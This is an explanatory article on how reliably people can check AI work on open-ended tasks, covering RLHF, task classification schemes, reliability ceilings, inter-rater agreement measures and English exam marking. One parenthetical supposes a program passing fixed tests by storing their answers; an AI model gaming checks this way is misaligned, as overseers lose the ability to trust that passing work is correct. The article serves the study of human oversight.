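# How well people can check AI work on open-ended tasks

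## What does it mean to check an AI's work, and what makes a task open-ended?

To check work is to judge whether it is correct, or at least good enough for its purpose. People often do this with AI output. For example, a programmer reads the code an assistant has written before adding it to a product, and a teacher skims a generated lesson plan before class. Anyone who makes such a judgement is a grader. How much a grader's judgement can be trusted depends a lot on the task. Anyone who can add can check a sum, but there is no answer key for a business plan or a short story, and people now give AI systems plenty of work of that kind.

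### Three uses of a human check

The most familiar use of checking is to accept or reject a piece of work. The grader needs an absolute verdict on whether the work is fit to use, and the main risk is false approval, which means accepting work that is wrong or unfit.

People also check work to measure a model. Graders compare two systems' answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer counts the wins. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that graders preferred answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to those from GPT-3, the model it was built from, about 85% of the time. Such comparisons have become a business. Arena, a company that grew out of a public ranking of chatbots by visitors' votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to *Lecture 8* of Nathan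 Lambert's course on training from human feedback.

Finally, human checks can supply the reward signal a model learns from. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes evaluation (finding out how well a system did) from feedback (information that helps it improve). It notes that people can give useful feedback only on work they can evaluate.

The best-known method of this last kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The rules of the board game Go determine the score, but nobody has a rule for scoring a short story, so RLHF derives the score from people's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write sample answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 requests. Next, the contractors ranked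 alternative outputs for the same request, across some 33,000 requests, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the main model answered a third set of about 31,000 requests. The reward model, rather than a person, scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model to earn higher scores.

The reward model stands in for human graders because they are expensive. People also give inconsistent scores, so developers ask them which of two answers is better, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns these pairwise comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts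 the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Lambert thinks much of the trouble with RLHF starts with combining whatever influenced the grader, whether helpfulness, tone, length or personal taste, into one number.

Later methods simplify the training or need less human work. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes one of each. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, which saves human labelling but makes the result depend on how good the principles are.

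Much of the work that people check for training is open-ended. Of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues used for their comparisons, 45.6% were for newly written text and 11.2% were for brainstorming, while 2.6% were for answers drawn from a given text. One of their sample requests is for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal.

The three uses can share the same errors. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated the finished model mainly by asking their own contractors to rate it, so a preference for long answers, for example, could have shaped the model and then raised its ratings. A separate group of graders who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is some evidence that the result didn't depend on the first group's quirks, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that both groups would make. The researchers describe the result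 as a fit to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people". Comparing two plans also doesn't show a buyer whether either is good, since the better one may still be bad.

### A plan for a clinic

Suppose that a manager asks a chatbot for "a one-page plan to cut waiting times at a clinic". The manager hasn't said which waiting times to cut. A patient may wait three weeks for an appointment and then forty minutes at the clinic, and shortening one wait can lengthen the other. If the clinic books more patients each morning, they get appointments sooner but wait longer once they arrive. The manager may have the average patient in mind, or the few who wait longest. Another nurse would help, and shorter consultations might too, but the manager hasn't said which of these the clinic would accept.

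Even if the manager settles all of this, they could sensibly accept many different plans. One might keep a few appointments free each morning for urgent cases. Another might use reminders so that fewer patients miss appointments, or move repeat prescriptions from the doctors to a nurse.

The equation 3x + 7 = 22 has a clear goal and one solution, which anyone can check by substituting 5 for x. SERC's teaching guide *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010) lists solving for x as an example of a well-structured problem. Education researchers call a problem ill-structured or ill-defined when its goals, concepts or criteria for success are partly unspecified. Such a problem calls for a claim supported by an argument. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *SP.248 Preparation Assignment*, a text for engineering students, solutions to these problems can be better or worse but never correct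 or incorrect, and their value depends on criteria that some group, such as the people affected, has agreed on.

An open-ended task is one whose goal is not fully specified, or which has many acceptable solutions, or both. The set of acceptable solutions is called the task's solution space. The equation's solution space contains a single number, while the clinic's is large and has no clear boundary.

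A numerical target, such as cutting the average time between arrival and consultation by a fifth, would turn such a task into a closed one. But the clinic could hit that target by making patients wait outside until a doctor is free, before anyone records their arrival. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses pairs of tasks to show what such targets can miss. Raising a company's revenue is closed because the figure shows whether it was done, while raising the value that the company creates for society is open because working out what that means is part of the job. The talk warns of Facebook's news feed, which could optimise the time people spent on the page but had no measure of what was valuable to them.

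### Four reasons why a check can be hard

People often lump such tasks together as "fuzzy" or "hard to verify". The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that this is like dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on how to test AI systems, distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to establish whether it was met. It helps to separate four reasons a task can be hard to verify, and small jobs at the same clinic show that each can occur without the others.

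A task's goal may be unclear. "What was our average waiting time last month?" has no definite answer until somebody decides whether to measure from booking or from arrival. After that, there is one right figure, and a clerk can confirm it from the records.

A clear task may still have many valid solutions. For example, hundreds of rotas might satisfy a request for next week's rota with two nurses on every shift and nobody working more than five days. No answer key can list them all, so the grader has to test each rota against the conditions, which is quick. Choosing the best of several valid rotas is harder because they all meet the conditions.

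The grader may lack the expertise or the time. Whether an X-ray shows a fracture can have a single right answer that a radiologist can see today but a receptionist can't. Checking can also take a long time even when it requires no special knowledge. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Money can pay for a second radiologist, but it can't settle how to define a word like "waiting". One reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* would separate tasks that are merely expensive to check from all other hard-to-check tasks, because the reader expects AI systems to take over the expensive ones much sooner.

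Some work also can't be checked until later. A forecast of how many patients will miss their appointments next month is a single number that anyone can check, but only once the month is over. Other checks take much longer. In Wei's example, someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

The one-page plan suffers from all four. It also illustrates what Ought sees as the basic problem of delegation. The manager asks an expert, human or machine, for help because the expert knows more, but that same gap in knowledge makes it hard for the manager to check the answer.

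### Why checking is often easier than doing

However, judging a thing usually takes less effort than making it. To solve a sudoku, a person must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9, which usually means trying and abandoning many candidates. Another person can check the finished grid without any such search, by reading its 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged.

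Computer science has a formal version of the contrast between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, so that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, though nobody has proved it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that a reliable checker is already a slow solver, since one can propose candidate solutions and test each in turn. A better solver shortens that search.

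People can also make checking easier by preparing for it in advance. Wei notes that understanding someone else's code can take as long as writing it, but with a set of tests that has good coverage, a computer can check any submitted program quickly. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Such tasks are verifiable, meaning that a stated procedure determines whether a solution is correct. However, the procedure only checks what it covers. CeSIA gives the example of security, where an attacker needs only one hole in a program but the checker has to rule out every hole.

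Checking is not always easier than doing, even when a task has an exact answer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models checked answers written by language models. Relative to how well they could solve each task, the models checked sudokus and mathematics problems more accurately than matrix products or factual questions. To confirm a date, for example, a checker needs to know it. Because the checkers were models, the experiment is evidence about the structure of the tasks and doesn't show how well people would check them.

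The main consideration is whether a bounded check exists, a term from *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics. A bounded check confirms an answer locally and with little effort, without redoing the work, as when a student puts a claimed solution back into the equation. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. Osano argues that to decide whether a population's growth follows one kind of curve or another, the grader needs nearly as much competence as it took to build the model, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The clinic plan needs both kinds of check. Anyone can see whether it fits on a page and whether the staff hours add up, but judging whether it would shorten the wait requires knowing why patients are waiting now.

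Lambert is more optimistic about judging work that has no right answer. He thinks people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, and he illustrates this by asking his audience to choose between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues informally that creative work widens the gap between judging and making, since the maker must produce something both good and new. It also acknowledges that judgement is only approximate without an exact check, so picking the best-looking candidate raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a good result.

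Lambert and Osano disagree less than they seem to. Pleasing the reader is a large part of a poem's purpose, so a reader's preference is close to being the standard for judging it. The plan is meant to get patients seen sooner, and the manager's pleasure in how well it is written does not make that happen. Judging the plan may still take less work than writing it, but a quick judgment can be wrong.

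### Ground truth, agreement and accuracy

Ground truth is the correct answer or verdict used to score a judgement. Accuracy is how often a grader's verdict matches the ground truth. Agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same work. Measuring agreement takes some care, since two people who guess will sometimes give the same verdict.

If five managers all approve the clinic plan and it then lengthens the wait, all five were wrong despite agreeing perfectly. Graders who share a blind spot will agree because of it, so we can't use their approval or their agreement to measure accuracy.

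People can sometimes judge work accurately even when the criteria are unclear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of spotting a bus in a picture. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a set of coloured dots a bus, yet people recognise one easily. The researchers use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" only for work that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. They include many research tasks in this category, though other researchers dispute this. As an example, they cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence.

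Sometimes a task has a ground truth that the grader can't see. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from this situation, with questions such as whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions. For a poem, there may be no ground truth beyond what readers like, so graders can measure little more than agreement. The clinic plan falls between these cases. Its goal is partly a matter of choice, but once the manager has chosen, they can check the appointment book after six months to see whether patients wait less. Even then, a mild flu season or a new receptionist may have contributed as much as the plan.

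## How can tasks be classified by openness and verifiability?

AI and education researchers tried to sort problems by how open they are long before anyone had to check a chatbot's work. AI researchers wanted to know which problems a computer could tackle, and education researchers wanted to know which ones teaching software could mark. Their classifications are still useful, but they tend to conflate how many solutions a task has with whether anyone can tell a good solution from a bad one, and these matter separately when people check AI work.

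### From well-structured to ill-structured problems

Much of this work goes back to an essay by one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, pointed out that "ill structured" is a leftover category, like "UFO": people apply it to whatever fails to be well structured. He thought nobody could give a formal definition of a well-structured problem either, so he listed six features that people had proposed. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them:

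1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply the test.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
3. The solver can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. The solver can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the solution acts on the outside world, the representation predicts accurately how the world will respond.
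6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The feature of a task that matters most for checking is whether it has a definite test that someone can apply. A test can be definite even when nobody can apply it. In chess, for example, the rules determine which move is best, but no computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Chess programs instead look for the move with the highest approximate score, and Simon noted that this move may be far from the one that wins. Today's programs beat every human player, but they still rely on approximate scores.

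Designing a house lacks even a definite test for solutions, unless the architect uses a standard design. The architect also can't list all the possible materials in advance (Simon's list includes camel hides and ice), or fully predict the finished building from drawings and models. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend, and nobody predicted that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building, an office tower in Manhattan.

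Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He came close to saying that every well-structured problem is an ill-structured one that somebody has formalised for a solver. The clinic manager does this by deciding that "cut waiting times" will mean cutting the average time between arrival and consultation by a fifth. Anyone with the records can then test whether a solution meets that target, but the test can't show whether the manager formalised the problem well.

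Education researchers also described problems that fall between Simon's two extremes. *Toward a Design Theory of Problem Solving* (Jonassen, 2000) describes problems as differing in structure, complexity and how much they depend on a particular subject. Structure and complexity can vary separately. A long tax return is complex but mostly well structured, while deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth is simple to state but poorly structured.

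Jonassen sorted hundreds of problems into eleven types, ranging from logical puzzles and routine procedures, such as factoring a quadratic equation, through story problems, decisions and fault-finding to design problems and dilemmas. His earlier work, from 1997, describes ill-structured problems as having multiple solutions and making solvers unsure which concepts and rules apply. However, the order of the types doesn't follow the number of solutions very closely. A mechanic may have dozens of ways to find out why a car won't start, and can tell whether the repair worked by turning the key. Dilemmas are at the ill-structured end of the range, even though a dilemma may offer only two courses of action.

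Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, focused on what the solver has to do rather than on the number of solutions. They call a problem ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver must "recharacterize" them. A concept is open-textured if nobody can settle in advance every case it applies to. For example, a clinic can say that chest pain is urgent and a repeat prescription isn't, but new cases will come up that this rule doesn't cover. Lynch and colleagues think "ill-defined" is itself open-textured, with no single fixed definition.

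Under their definition, whoever solves an ill-defined problem first replaces it with a more definite one, so the grader has to judge the replacement as well as the solution. A chatbot that receives the clinic manager's request might take "waiting times" to mean the forty minutes in the waiting room and write a sound plan for shortening that wait. A manager who checks only whether the plan would work may never notice that it does nothing about the three-week wait for an appointment.

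A task can be ill-defined even when its subject is well-defined. *Revisiting Ill-Definedness and the Consequences for ITSs* (Mitrovic and Weerasinghe, 2009) draws this distinction for intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that set problems for students and comment on their attempts. SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases, is well-defined because it has a fixed grammar and every expression has a fixed meaning. But turning a person's request into an SQL query is an ill-defined task, because the request is often ambiguous and no set procedure leads from it to the query.

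Their tutoring programs can still mark such work. A teacher supplies one preferred solution, and the program compares a student's attempt with it using constraints, which are conditions that any correct solution must meet. The program can therefore accept correct queries that differ from the teacher's. Mitrovic and Weerasinghe suggest that the same approach could work for designing an energy-efficient house with three bedrooms. The constraints would cover the bedrooms and the energy use and leave the appearance to the designer.

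Tasks can be classified the same way and still differ in how easily people can check them. One comparison of tasks lists both SQL queries and essays as having an abstract goal, no procedure and multiple correct solutions. But anyone can test a query by running it on a small database and seeing whether it returns the right rows, which isn't possible with an essay.

### Five classes of problem

A scale proposed a year later in *Considering Ill-Definedness Of Problems From The Aspect Of Solution Space* (Le, Menzel and Pinkwart, 2010) does include verifiability. It was meant to help designers of tutoring systems decide how to model a problem. The scale starts from two ways in which correct solutions can differ. They can use different strategies, which are general approaches, or different implementations, which are particular ways of carrying out a strategy. When planning a journey, going by car,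 train or plane are different strategies, and each possible driving route is a different implementation of going by car.

Tasks in Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules, illustrate all five classes. Most of these tasks concern the return on an investment.

**Class 1: one strategy and one implementation.** The student fills in the missing operator in "S ___ 4+5" so that S becomes the sum. The answer is "is". (An equals sign won't do, because in Prolog it would set S to the unevaluated expression 4+5.)

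**Class 2** tasks have one strategy but several implementations. In the example, the student must write an arithmetic expression to complete a rule that computes the return R on an investment X after N years at a fixed interest rate Y. If "return" means the final sum and Y is a fraction, then R = X(1 + Y)^N. The student can arrange the expression in various ways, such as multiplying in a different order, but can't use a different approach.

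**Class 3 tasks allow a limited number of strategies.** The student writes the whole rule and chooses how to compute the return. They can use the formula or add the interest year by year, either working backwards from the last year or carrying a running balance forward from the initial deposit.

**Class 4: a great variety of strategies, with verifiable solutions.** An example task is to develop a calculator for return on investment. The student has to split the work into sub-problems and choose a strategy for each, including how to represent the data and which helper rules to define. Five sub-problems with three strategies each would give 243 combinations, but another student might split the work differently, so nobody knows the total number in advance.

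**Class 5 tasks allow many strategies, and nobody can verify their solutions.** The example is developing an investment simulation system. Parts of it can be tested, but it should also be useful and acceptable to many different groups of users. Because these groups will disagree, Le and colleagues say that no formal check can settle whether a solution is correct.

The order makes sense for somebody building a tutoring system, which has to give advice as well as a verdict. Suppose a student's program returns 1,102.50 for the investment above, which is the balance after two years instead of three. If the student used the formula, the exponent is wrong, and if the student added interest year by year, the program stopped too soon. Useful advice depends on knowing which approach the student took. Le and colleagues warn that a hint about the wrong strategy can confuse the student, as when someone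 planning a train journey receives hints about driving. So every additional strategy makes it harder to give useful advice, even though anyone with a calculator can see that 1,102.50 is wrong.

Le, Loll and Pinkwart (2013) revised the scale in *Operationalizing the Continuum between Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problems for Educational Technology*. They classify a problem by whether solution strategies exist, how much the implementation of each strategy can vary, and whether a solution can be verified. Class 3 now covers problems with a known number of typical strategies, and class 4 covers those with strategies "beyond the anticipation of a teacher". The largest change is that the line between classes 4 and 5 now depends on whether a computer can verify the solution.

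That makes the line easier to draw, but it also moves some problems across it. A mathematician can check a proof written in ordinary prose, but a computer in 2013 generally couldn't, so the problem belongs in class 5 of the revised scale. If somebody rewrites the proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can confirm it and the problem moves to class 4, although the theorem is the same.

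Le and colleagues claim that the revised scale helps researchers choose a modelling technique and gives them a shared vocabulary for ill-defined problems. Neither benefit would show that people classify problems consistently. To test that, researchers could have several teachers classify the same problems separately and compare the results. The teachers seem likely to disagree about what is "beyond the anticipation of a teacher", since an experienced teacher can anticipate more than a new one.

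Elstner, Kolyada and colleagues (2024) similarly sorted shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem, into four classes by properties of their solution spaces. They derived the classes from 12 university courses to help instructors match a course to its teaching goals.

### Openness and verifiability come apart

From class 1 to class 4 of the 2010 scale, the number of possible solutions grows while each solution stays verifiable. Class 5 tasks have about the same variety of solutions as class 4 tasks, but the solutions can't be verified. The scale therefore measures the number of solutions up to class 4 and verifiability in the last step. Combining the two properties in one scale matters because some tasks with many possible solutions are easy to verify and some with few are hard to verify.

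Consider a program that must put any list of names in alphabetical order and that counts as acceptable if it passes a fixed set of tests. There are many well-known sorting methods, each of which a programmer can write in countless ways, so the solution space has no practical limit. Checking a submission still takes a computer a moment. (A program could pass by storing the answers to the tests, which would show that the tests were too weak for the real purpose. The verdict on whether it passed would still be correct.)

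Now suppose the clinic asks an AI system whether to charge patients who miss appointments. The only possible answers are yes and no. A charge might free up appointments by making patients more careful, but it might also keep poorer patients from booking. People who agreed on the size of both effects could still disagree about which matters more. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called policy problems of this sort "wicked". They argued that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good or objective definition of fairness to test a policy against.

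The question about charges doesn't fit the 2010 scale, where all unverifiable problems have a great variety of strategies. It fits in class 5 of the 2013 version, which is defined as the problems whose solutions a computer can't verify. But class 5 then includes both problems with two possible answers and problems with unlimited ones, so a higher class no longer means a larger solution space.

Offering only two answers often hides how open a question is. The clinic could instead charge a small fee, exempt some patients or send more reminders, and a good adviser would say so. But the clinic's board may have to vote on one particular proposal, and leaving out the alternatives doesn't give the board a way to verify its choice.

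Examinations can close a problem more completely. *Ill-Structured Problems as Multiple-Choice Items* describes test questions that have a fixed set of answers but require people to go beyond the information provided and supply more of the structure themselves. A trial compared these questions with two kinds of ordinary logical reasoning question and found no indication that the ill-structured ones measured a different ability. On Simon's view, this may be because whoever wrote the options and the answer key had already done much of the structuring. That isn't true of a policy vote, where nobody has an answer key.

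*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes tasks on eight dimensions, with separate ones for how well defined the task is, how well defined its output is, and how much auditing it requires. An audit can cover the output, the process behind it, or both. For example, when an AI system writes code for an economic model, the code may run without errors and still rest on a wrong assumption about the market, so the user should check both the assumptions and the results. A request for a few additional thoughts on a subject may require no audit. How much a task needs checking is separate from how well people can check it, since a strategic recommendation may badly need an audit and be very hard to audit.

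### Clear criteria and accurate judgement

"Verifiable" also combines two things. A task may have stated criteria or lack them, and people may judge its results well or badly.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they credit to the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. For a fuzzy task, such as concluding what a research paper implies, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

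Fuzzy tasks can also be classified by how well people can supervise them. Spotting a bus in a picture is easy to supervise because people do it accurately without written criteria. The hardest tasks to supervise are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The word "systematically" matters because extra graders can correct random mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose five graders judge a piece of work independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. A majority vote will then be right about 84% of the time. If the work misleads people, so that each grader has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single grader.

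Tasks are also often less crisp than they look. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model so that developers can fix it. Successful attacks can be counted, but somebody or something has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret what it did. The investment calculator is also slightly fuzzy, since "return" could mean the final 1,157.63 or the gain of 157.63.

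Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise and those that are hard to supervise, but the distinction matters for crisp tasks too. A person who reads a long computer program without running it can overlook a mistake, even if the program has an exact specification. Clear criteria make accurate judgement possible, but applying them may take tools or time that the grader doesn't have.

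### A ceiling on reliability

Tasks can also be classified by how much of the right answer the request contains. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a "reliability ceiling" for each task and argues that no model, however large, can exceed it. The definition comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss).

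Let X be the request and Y the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which the request reduces it. The ceiling is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

For example, suppose a clinic's chatbot only answers questions about when a branch opens, and seven, eight, nine and ten o'clock are equally likely answers, which is two bits of uncertainty. A patient asks about Saturday without naming a branch, which leaves two equally likely answers, or one bit. If every request is like this, the ceiling is one half. A larger model can't raise it, because the request doesn't contain the missing information.

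Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u.

The resolvable part, δ_r, comes from information that exists but is missing from the request. In the example, it accounts for the whole shortfall because the patient can say which branch she means. The subjective part, δ_u, comes from questions with no fixed answer, such as some aesthetic judgements. A user's known preference for short sentences counts as resolvable because the user can state it.

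Separating resolvable from subjective shortfall gives three types of task. A fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic, has neither. An ideally verifiable task has only a resolvable shortfall. Majumdar's examples include medical diagnosis, where more tests can help, and code with an ambiguous specification, where clarification can help. An unverifiable task has some subjective shortfall, as in creative writing or open-ended advice.

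On this account, a task can have many solutions and still be verifiable. Majumdar treats two programs with different variable names and methods as equivalent if both pass the test suite, so code with a complete specification keeps a ceiling of 1. This agrees with the sorting example and separates openness from verifiability more clearly than the five-class scale does.

As evidence, Majumdar compares language models' best scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. On most of the writing benchmarks, the leading models had nearly equal scores well below the maximum, as expected if they had reached a ceiling. When the leading models were nearly tied on mathematics benchmarks with exact checkers, their scores were close to perfect. This pattern fits the theory, but there are other explanations. For instance, graders may seldom give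 full marks for writing, or may be too inconsistent to detect further improvement.

Majumdar also uses "verifiable" differently than a grader would, to mean that the request and its context determine the answer, whether or not anybody can confirm it. Finding the best move in a chess position should therefore count as fully verifiable, because the rules and the position determine that move. But as Simon observed, nobody can in practice use them to test whether a move is the best one.

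"Unverifiable" and "hard to supervise" also mean different things. Majumdar calls a task unverifiable when it has no fixed right answer. When Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise, they mean that people get the answer wrong, which assumes a right answer exists. A short story written to please one reader is unverifiable in Majumdar's sense, but that reader can easily judge it. More evidence could settle whether a new drug is safe, but a doctor who relies on a persuasive summary may be confidently wrong.

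### AI tasks on three properties

It therefore seems better to describe a task by three properties than to place it on a single scale: the size of its solution space, whether there are stated criteria for success, and how accurately people judge the results. The table classifies some tasks that people might give an AI system by these properties. The classifications are the author's judgements, not measurements, and the last column assumes that the person checking the work is a competent adult without special training unless it says otherwise.

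| Task | Size of solution space | Stated criteria? | Accuracy of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 3x + 7 = 22 | One solution | Yes | High |
| Say whether a picture contains a bus | One solution | No | High |
| Say whether an X-ray shows a fracture | One solution | Partly | High for a radiologist, low for most others |
| Find the best move in a difficult chess position | Usually one or a few | Yes, but nobody can apply them fully | Low, and imperfect even for strong players |
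| Draw up a staff rota that meets fixed conditions | Large | Yes | High |
| Write a program that must pass fixed tests | Practically unlimited | Yes | High if the grader runs the tests, lower from reading alone |
| Decide whether to charge for missed appointments | At most two | None that everyone accepts | Undefined until somebody sets the priorities |
| Write a short story for a particular reader | Practically unlimited | No | High for that reader's own enjoyment, otherwise often undefined |
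| Write a plan to cut waiting times at a clinic | Large | Partly, once the manager has set a goal | Uncertain, and probably low until results come in |
| Conclude what a set of experiments implies | Varies | Few | Varies widely, and can be systematically wrong |

The number of solutions a task has is a poor guide to how well people can check the work. The bus question and the chess position each have about one solution, but people are good at judging only one of them. The rota and the clinic plan both have many, but a clerk can check the rota in a few minutes.

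Stated criteria are a better guide, but they can mislead when they measure the wrong thing. The clinic, for example, could hit its target by keeping patients outside. Anyone can judge accurately whether it met the target, but that may not help them judge whether patients are better off, which was the manager's original question. A rating of "high" in the last column therefore applies only to a particular question.

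The placements also depend on the grader and the tools available. Tests make the program easier to check, and a radiologist can determine what the X-ray shows, but there is no similarly quick way to check the clinic plan. To measure how accurately managers judge such plans, someone would have to record their verdicts in advance and compare them with what happened to the waiting times.

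## How reliably do people judge open-ended human work, and how is that measured?

Researchers have measured how often different graders reach the same verdict on open-ended human work, including essays marked by teachers, art judged by juries and papers reviewed by other researchers. The results give a baseline for graders of AI work, but they are easy to misread because researchers use several measures of agreement, and the same graders can score above 0.9 on one and about 0.1 on another.

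### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two managers each read 100 plans for cutting waiting times at a clinic, pass or fail each plan, and give the same verdict on 72. Whether 72% is good agreement depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each manager passed a random 80% of the plans, then on average both would pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%.

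Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two managers' kappa is (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125. If each had passed 50% of the plans, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 72 matching verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.44.

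The counts show why the same raw agreement can mean such different things. In the first case, the managers agree on passing 66 plans and failing six. Each manager fails 20 plans, so the other agrees with only six of those failures. In the second case, each manager fails 50 plans and the other agrees with 36 of those failures. That difference matters to anyone who relies on the managers to catch bad plans. But a low kappa isn't always the graders' fault, because when almost all the work is acceptable, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements bring kappa close to zero.

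### What averaging removes

When graders give scores instead of verdicts, researchers usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work, as graders in general see them, rather than from the quirks of a particular grader. If a single grader's reliability is 0.4, two graders' scores will correlate at about 0.4, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

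The correlation between two groups' ratings doesn't measure whether one group is stricter. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a review of a method for rating creativity, describes a comparison in which film critics' ratings correlated very highly with novices', even though the critics gave much lower scores. Two such groups would rank films in nearly the same order but still disagree about which ones should pass.

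Averaging several graders' scores makes them more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders from the reliability r of one:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.4, the average of four graders has a reliability of about 0.73 (1.6 / 2.2), and the average of ten about 0.87 (4 / 4.6). Of the variation in one grader's scores, 0.4 is shared with other graders and 0.6 is peculiar to that grader. If graders' peculiarities are independent, averaging ten graders shrinks the 0.6 to 0.06 and leaves the 0.4 unchanged, so the reliability is 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.87.

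The formula counts everything the graders share as signal, including their shared mistakes. Suppose half of the shared variation in their scores reflects the quality of the plans, and the other half reflects a liking for confident prose, which is unrelated to quality. As more graders are added, reliability approaches 1. But the correlation between the average score and the real quality of the plans rises only from 0.45 with one grader to 0.66 with ten, and it can't exceed 0.71 however many graders there are.

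A large panel's combined ratings can also be reliable when its members agree very little. In another comparison that Cseh and Jeffries describe, 106 college students and 10 poets rated the creativity of more than 200 poems. The students' combined ratings had a reliability of 0.94, and the poets' had 0.83. When the researchers cut the student panel to ten, its reliability fell to 0.53. Applied to the two ten-person panels, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.10 for one student and 0.33 for one poet. It would take about 43 students to match the ten poets' reliability, and even then the students' average might favour different poems. Cseh and Jeffries conclude that novices' ratings probably don't track experts' ratings closely enough to replace them.

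### Exam marking in England

England's exam boards check their examiners by mixing pre-marked answers into each examiner's work. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and give each a "definitive" mark. These typically make up about one in 20 of the answers an examiner sees, and the examiner doesn't know which they are. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones may get guidance or retraining, or may have to stop marking.

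In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used about 16.4 million marks from summer 2017. Most came from these checks, and the rest came from answers marked by two examiners. They calculated how far examiners' marks typically differed from the definitive marks on each question, then added up the differences over a whole exam paper. From this they estimated the probability that a candidate receives the grade the definitive marks would have produced. The table gives the average probability for a single paper in some subjects.

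| Subject | Exam papers studied | Average probability of the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 37 | 86.1% |
| Physics | 45 | 80.5% |
| French | 14 | 74.1% |
| Psychology | 15 | 64.0% |
| Geography | 31 | 60.2% |
| English language | 19 | 51.5% |
| English literature | 27 | 51.0% |
| History | 64 | 50.9% |
| Business studies | 15 | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 11 | 44.6% |

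Most qualifications combine several papers, and errors on one partly cancel errors on another. For whole qualifications, a candidate's probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. The probability of receiving that grade or one next to it was at least 95% in every qualification.

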